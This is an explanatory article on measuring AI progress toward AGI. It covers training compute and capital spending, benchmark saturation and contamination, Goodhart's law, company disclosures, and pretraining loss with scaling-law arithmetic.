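# Tracking progress toward advanced AI: capability milestones compared with compute, trends, surveys and markets

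## What it means to track progress toward advanced AI

Tracking progress toward advanced AI means gathering evidence about how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving, and how far they are from a level of ability that people care about. Usually that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. No one can measure that distance directly, so people estimate it from indirect evidence: what companies spend on building AI, how models score on tests, what experts and investors expect, and which particular tasks models have completed. Each kind of evidence comes from a different stage in the making and use of a model, which explains most of the disagreements between them.

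### How developers build and run a model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, describes the development of a general-purpose AI model as a series of overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean data, then pretrain the model, which is a large network of simple connected units. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake. A language model is trained to predict what comes next in a text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better; perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by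 OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from one simple process, pretraining, and that most other techniques merely harness it.

Developers turn a base model into a useful assistant in a stage called post-training. The most important method at this stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good results and penalises it for poor ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Automatic checks cost little, but they exist only for some kinds of work. RL has brought gains in coding and mathematics, where such checks exist. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that developers have more trouble using RL when success is hard to define exactly or takes a long time to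 judge, as with choosing what to research next.

Models also use compute while answering. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before giving a final answer, and on hard problems a longer chain often produces a better answer. Developers also add software that lets the model plan, use tools and act on a computer. A model therefore has no single level of ability, because its score depends on how long it is allowed to reason, which tools it has, and how hard testers try to get its best work.

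The balance between these sources of improvement shifts. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from compute used when models are run. Progress in pretraining has since sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent testing organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A measure that covers only one stage of development can therefore seem to track overall progress well for two years and then miss most of it in the third.

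### From inputs to effects

Resources go into training, which produces a model with certain capabilities. People then use the model, and that use affects the world.

| Link in the chain | What happens there | Signals that take a reading there |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Companies buy chips, power, data and researchers' time | Capital spending, training compute |
| Training | Developers turn those inputs into a model | Pretraining loss |
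| Capability | The finished model can or cannot do a given task | Test scores, composite indexes, capability milestones |
| Use | People and firms put the model to work | User numbers, revenue, length of the tasks people hand over |
| Effects | That work changes the economy, science or security | Productivity, employment, recorded harms |

The table does not list expert surveys and market prices separately because they reflect what people believe about the whole chain. How informative they are depends on the evidence those people had.

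An input signal is a measure of what developers use to build AI, such as compute, money, chips or power. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included some models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the figure. Outsiders who inferred it from the models' capabilities would have guessed too high.

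An aggregate signal is one number that summarises many tests, models or opinions. An example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI fits to results on many tests. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored 158.55, and GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 155.07 three months earlier. The units have no meaning in themselves, but the two scores show that the later model did better across the tests, and by how much relative to other models. They do not show which new things it can do.

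A capability milestone is a specified thing that an AI system either has or has not been shown to do. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* describes milestones as specific capabilities on the path from the present day to AGI, useful for grounding arguments about timelines and for giving notice before any obvious alarm. In 2026, METR tested one such milestone by asking models to design new AI evaluations and having its own researchers score the results. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the results useful. As of November 2026, no model had reached this milestone. A failure like this is weaker evidence than a success, because a better set-up might have drawn out better work, whereas one convincing success is enough to show that a model has the capability.

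Several widely used measures are hybrids. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. It is calculated from the model's successes and failures on many particular tasks, so it resembles a set of milestones, but the published figure is an aggregate. Effective compute is training compute, an input, adjusted for better algorithms, and making that adjustment requires measuring how well models perform. Pretraining loss is an aggregate of performance over a body of text, but it is an intermediate measure between training inputs and performance on tasks, and it falls as developers add compute. Anyone can also turn an aggregate into a milestone by choosing a value and waiting for the first model to pass it.

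### Five questions to ask of any signal

A signal's strengths and weaknesses depend on how early it gives warning, whether it measures what matters, whether it allows comparison across developers and years, whether developers can game it, and who can see it.

The earliest indicators come from the start of the chain, where companies commit money to data centres before the models they will train there exist. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay that contrasts a slow and a fast path to AGI, lists continued geometric growth in data-centre spending among the signs of the fast path, because it reflects both the resources available and the private confidence of the largest companies. Loss comes later, but still before the model is finished. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that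 researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Test results and milestones come last, and the public sees them later still. As 机器之心 pointed out, the data Kaplan published included internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released by early December. It is less clear what an early signal will lead to, and Bengio and colleagues see substantial uncertainty in how today's investments will translate into capability.

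Any signal of AI progress raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Someone who saw only the loss figures would have thought the two models equally capable. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress such figures miss in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. With base-model perplexity held constant, these models' ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). It is unclear whether this estimate applies to the leading closed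 models.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for another problem with test scores. Results in tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. There is reason to expect this gap to persist, because testers prefer tasks with answers they can check, and reinforcement learning works best on those same tasks. Scores are therefore likely to rise fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test.

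An otherwise good measure can fail because its results aren't comparable between models or over time. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and each developer splits text differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100 units. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, the loss per token is 1.0 for the first model and about 0.71 for the second. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this objection within a day of OpenAI's publication, noting that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Comparisons over time within one company can fail in the same way. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, records a concern that the company's published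 curve may not correct for the change.

### Benchmarks, saturation and Goodhart's law

Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so researchers can give different models the same test. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses the broader term "evaluation" for the whole process of measuring a model, including the test conditions and the grading.

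As models improve, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, was the standard benchmark for years. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that developers report no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. According to the same study, a developer may also drop a test because of cost or positioning.

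Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure benchmark saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R, and define the saturation index as exp(−R²). The index approaches 1 when the top scores are too close to tell apart and 0 when they are well separated. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high or very high saturation.

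That count depends heavily on how the method handles test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which the top model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, this adjustment gives an index of about 0.93, or very high saturation. Using all 1,000 questions gives about 0.09, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to full test sizes across their sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), so it is more reliable than the count. The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are, so a test that every model does equally badly on can look saturated.

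Age and size were the properties most consistently associated with saturation in the study. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and larger ones less. Even so, about 43% of benchmarks from the previous two years were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Testers respond by building harder tests. METR added tasks to its time-horizon suite that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. In their report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

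Contamination is a separate fault, in which a test's questions, or close variants of them, enter a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory and not ability. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, increasingly reflected whether a model's training data had included the relevant code. In their study, private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret, were no less saturated than public ones. The sample had only four private benchmarks, so this is thin evidence against secrecy as a remedy. The result does fit the explanation they favour, that years of tuning models to one fixed format narrow the gaps between them even when no question leaks.

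All this reflects Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops measuring well. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. A measure tracks what it stands for only under the conditions in which somebody first observed the link, and people who are paid, praised or regulated according to the measure change those conditions. A benchmark gives developers a reason to raise their scores by any route, whereas a limit gives them a reason to look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text worse and so appear less advanced, while losing almost no ability. Developers can also shift their effort to work the measure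 doesn't cover, without manipulating the measure itself. Lorica relays Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning.

### Who can see a signal, and who needs one

Anyone can read a share price or test a released model, but outsiders can see loss curves, unreleased models and how much AI is speeding up a laboratory's own research only if the developer allows it. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* calls that last item probably the most important question of all and doubts that anyone outside the leading laboratories will be able to observe it. METR did gain inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its evaluators could state their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative,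 on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. An independent assessment of this kind is better than the company's word alone, but much weaker than evidence that others can check.

How much each weakness matters depends on who is tracking progress. Forecasters want early signals and can tolerate noise, since they may combine many sources and revise their estimates every month. Vague questions are a bigger problem for them. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* argues that "AGI" has no agreed test and suggests focusing on specific capabilities, impacts or conditions for catastrophe.

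Regulators have less freedom in choosing a measure, because a figure that decides whether a legal duty applies must mean the same thing for every company, be hard for firms to evade, and be checkable by outsiders. A crude measure that anyone can calculate may therefore serve them better than an accurate one that only the laboratory can see. Regulators also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench policies that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

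Developers can see nearly everything about their own models, but they have difficulty establishing the limits of what those models can do. Many have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities bear on decisions about developing or releasing a model, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum explains in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). To release a model under such a framework, a company has to show what the model cannot do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that companies justify releases partly with upper bounds on risk, and that the tests able to supply such bounds are running out. A low score on a hard test can support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but when a model scores near-perfectly, the test can't show where its ability ends.

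## Compute and capital: measuring what goes into AI

Counts of chips or dollars have no top score, unlike tests, which stop being informative once models get everything right. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the input forecasters follow most closely. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, each tenfold increase in training compute has historically brought a steady gain across many tasks. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law.

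### Estimating training compute

When a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of text it was trained on, anyone can estimate its pretraining compute with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable connection strengths) and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

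The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, and it gives a badly wrong estimate if someone uses the wrong N. Many recent models activate only part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them per token, so using the full number would make the estimate 18 times too high.

Developers of closed models usually publish neither the number of parameters, N, nor the number of training tokens, D. Analysts then estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved in practice. Epoch AI used hardware figures to estimate what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5, because it had better evidence about the chips and the running time than about the number of operations. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000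 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days.

The same figures give a rough compute estimate. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, the two low figures imply 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the two high figures 5.7 × 10^26. The two underlying estimates are unlikely to both be wrong in the same direction, and if their errors are independent, the plausible range narrows to about a factor of three. Uncertainty about utilisation widens it again. A factor of three is only about eight months of growth for a quantity that grows fivefold a year.

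Inferring compute from how well a model performs is less reliable, and for Anthropic's 2026 models it would have given too high a figure.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI compiles estimates of these inputs from financial filings, power disclosures, analysts' reports and its own study of data centres. The growth rates below come from that work, including the group's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November.

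| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | Since 2020 |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4× (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×) | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | About 3× | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |
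| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 |

Training costs have risen by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Multiplying this by the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the observed growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown at a similar rate since 2010, by a factor of 4.4 a year, mostly because developers spent more. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

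The fivefold figure describes the models that used the most compute, which are not always the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Growth of 5× a year would have taken them past fifty times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI also has little data on closed models released since early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

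The total stock of chips is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times as many as a year earlier. Some of those chips were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million.

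Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much AI computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (90% interval 1.3 to 2.2 million), Google DeepMind 1.6 million (1.0 to 2.5 million), Anthropic 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million), Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million (0.6 to 1.6 million) and SpaceXAI 0.6 million (0.55 to 0.7 million). The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Data centres have also grown since then. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre in November 2026, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as OpenAI used in total eleven months earlier.

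In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud businesses, would spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year. In May, Epoch AI expected industry-wide capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. Spending by individual developers has grown faster than spending across the industry. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

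### What companies disclose

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its total computing capacity over several years. It gave the figures as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, Epoch AI had to assume which chips OpenAI was using. As a check, it divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar answer.

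Ownership figures can mislead because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore separates the capacity a developer uses from the capacity it owns. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, but in a list of owners those chips would be counted as its competitor's.

Companies do not routinely publish the training compute of individual models. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that companies could do so right away, since they already know the figures.

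It also matters what the compute is for. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on compute for research and training, and $2.7 billion on inference (running models for users). Epoch AI derived the inference figure from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue as the cost of serving customers. On these numbers, about three-fifths of Anthropic's compute budget went to research and training. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between the two uses. The final training runs that produce released models account for only part of the research share, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

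In September 2026 Anthropic released figures on its own use of compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow what happens inside AI companies. According to a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, safety research took 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Within the research and development that AI led, the safety share was 12%.

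One week is a short sample, and the percentages depend on what Anthropic counts as safety research and on the classifier that sorted the work. 박정환 notes that outsiders could verify them only if the company published its category definitions and someone reran the classifier on a random subset. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that third-party auditors regularly check disclosures like these. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing the work the company reports, and that the company has no other chips. The second task may be harder, because it requires an inventory of everything the company owns or rents worldwide.

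### Why inputs make useful signals

Compute leaves evidence that outsiders can check. Large data centres are visible from above and need contracted power supplies, and AI chip makers report their sales. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Counting chips also avoids a problem with capability tests, which is that a developer might have reasons to make its model look weak.

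Inputs are also visible early. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of those that will open in 2028 are already under construction or at least planned. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the size of Colossus 2. OpenAI internally forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Plans slip, and companies have reasons to announce large ones, but a developer would find it hard to acquire ten times as much compute within a year unnoticed.

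Physical limits also constrain forecasts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and they already take up about half of its most advanced capacity, according to 80,000 Hours. Until now, AI chip production could grow quickly by displacing other products, mainly phone chips. After one more doubling, it could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

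The leading developers have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did the same, and capital spending would have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

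### Effective compute

These limits all apply to compute, but capability can grow faster than compute because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Effective compute includes those gains by measuring how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of an earlier reference date.

If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls from C₀ to C₀ / a^t after t years. For example, if algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that requires 10^25 FLOP today would require 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, in two years. It would require 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP with twofold annual improvement and about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP with fourfold.

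80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of compute about three times as effective each year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. Over five years, it grows by a factor of about 250,000. More and better chips, running for longer, account for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 240. On these estimates, someone who tracks only hardware misses almost half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

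Algorithmic progress, which raw compute leaves out, is the hardest part to measure. Researchers estimate it by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same score on a test, so the estimate depends on which test they use. Effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for algorithmic progress, is probably a better guide to capability. But people can count raw compute without testing any models, and effective compute loses much of that advantage.

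### Reinforcement learning, thinking time and distillation

RL has changed how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Epoch AI argues that the reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024 let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

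Part of this gain can happen only once. While RL was a tiny fraction of training compute, developers could expand it much faster than their overall budgets. 80,000 Hours reports that RL now accounts for most training compute, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. This change also makes the rule for estimating compute from parameters and tokens less reliable. If RL accounts for most training compute, the rule misses most of the total, because a model generates many attempts at each problem during RL and pretraining token counts don't include them.

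Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. OpenAI found that its o1 model's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as the model was given up to 100 times more thinking time. 80,000 Hours estimates that someone willing to pay 100,000 times more could get capabilities two years earlier than they would otherwise arrive.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, raises a different difficulty. The smaller model can be cheap to train, but it benefits from the expensive run that produced the larger model, and Epoch AI asks whether the total should include both. The question has political consequences. Anthropic argues that "distillation attacks" on American models, together with evasion of export controls, have let Chinese laboratories follow closely behind the frontier. Anthropic competes with those laboratories,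 so it has an interest in the argument. Whatever the cause, the lag is short. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year, through open models small enough to run on a personal computer.

### Cases where the stronger model used less compute

The best-documented case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI says that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model because that gave better returns, and that doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company could spare while its competitors were gaining.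 OpenAI has not confirmed Epoch AI's compute estimates.

Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This is weaker evidence because it is an outsider's view of what OpenAI thought. Similarly, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies.

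Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests a larger gap. If some of the models that advanced the frontier were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, a 2025 model. The comparison holds only if both figures cover the same stages of training.

Compute still seems to matter. 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of the trend on a composite of benchmarks, and that the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would soon run out of cheap gains from post-training.

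A company can put more effort into AI research even as its final training runs get smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's training run shrank. Much of that money paid for the experiments that made the smaller run possible. A company's total research compute may therefore be a better measure of its effort than the compute used to train any one model.

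*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Quadrupling research compute while labour stayed the same would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them, and that after allowing for this, AI's share falls below half. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on them.

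### Capital spending as a signal

Money is a less direct measure than compute. Companies buy chips because they expect to profit or fear falling behind, and investors fund them for similar reasons. Spending may rise because the technology is improving quickly or because people are too optimistic about it. A bubble and a breakthrough can look much the same for several years, with record orders, new construction and rising share prices, and they can happen together. In Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, for example, many investors lost their money, but the country still gained railways.

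How much compute a dollar buys also changes. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. As Axios notes, some capital spending goes to leases, power contracts and maintenance, so a 70% rise in spending does not imply a 70% rise in compute.

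Use of the new capacity is a better clue. Chip rental prices rose, whereas idle chips should have pushed them down if companies had built far more than their customers wanted. Axios reported that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. This is evidence against a simple glut, at least in early 2026, but it is weaker evidence about the data centres that will open in 2028. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI probably caused much of the shortage. Both have paid for compute partly with investors' money, so some of the demand may reflect the same optimism that led companies to build the supply.

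Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers have to decide that the product is worth paying for. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI companies' revenue is about $100 billion a year and has grown more than threefold a year since 2022. That is about a tenth of the annual rate of capital spending. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since data centres last for years and the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. Even so, much of the spending makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

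Capital is supposed to indicate AI progress, but it also affects it. AI spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after 2026. An economic crisis could delay larger training runs by several years, even if researchers had found nothing wrong with the methods. The slowdown would be gradual, because companies would keep their existing chips, and even flat spending would add to the world's stock of compute for years.

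## Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Pretraining loss is an early measure of what a developer gets from the compute and capital it puts into a model. Developers used to keep their loss figures secret, but OpenAI published its record on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic published its own on 4 December. Both records show loss falling faster in 2026 than before.

### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

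At each point in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Cross-entropy loss measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word, given the words before it.

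Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, 1.54, is the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 4.6. This means the model's average uncertainty is about that of a choice between four or five equally likely words. If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, the loss falls to 1.30 and the perplexity to 3.7. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI's chart uses "log-perplexity", another name for the loss.

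Loss also measures compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store that text using the model, and a loss of 1.54 corresponds to about 2.2 bits per token. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor and considers progress on better compressors the key to understanding how AI advances. The idea is that a model can't predict the next line of a program or a proof well without learning something about how programs and proofs work. Researchers measure loss on text held out of training so that a model can't score well by memorising.

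### What the scaling law predicts

The usual form of the scaling law is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because no model could predict the text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

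In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the constants by training several hundred models. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

Doubling the parameters of that model would lower its loss by 0.018, and doubling the data would lower it by 0.029. Without more data, even infinitely many parameters would lower the loss only to 1.85. Growing both tenfold would take 100 times the compute and lower the loss to 1.81, halving the distance to E. The next hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only about half as much.

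If compute grows fivefold a year and developers divide the growth evenly between parameters and data, loss falls by about 0.053 in the first year and 0.042 in the second. Steady exponential growth in compute should therefore reduce loss by less each year. If the decline speeds up, there must be another cause, such as a sudden increase in compute or a better training method.

The constants apply only to one kind of text and one way of training. Better algorithms or cleaner data give a lower loss for the same N and D. The constants are also hard to estimate. When Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the DeepMind data, they estimated E at about 1.82, much closer to the losses models had already reached. Forecasts of how much further loss can fall depend heavily on E, which nobody can observe directly.

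### Why abilities can jump when loss does not

Suppose a problem has a ten-token answer and counts as solved only if the model gets every token right. The chance that the model writes that answer is the product of the ten token probabilities, which equals e^(−10ℓ), where ℓ is the average loss per token of the answer.

| Average loss on the answer | Typical probability per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
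|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |

Loss falls by the same amount at each step, but the success rate rises by less than one percentage point at the first step and by 32 points at the last. Someone who tracked only the success rate would see little progress for a long time and then a rapid increase.

Averaging over a large body of text can also hide a change. Most tokens are easy to predict, but a few require difficult reasoning. If one token in a thousand is difficult and a model raises its probability from 1% to 50%, the overall loss falls by only 0.004. That is about two months of progress at the rate OpenAI's loss was falling before 2026, too little to notice on a chart.

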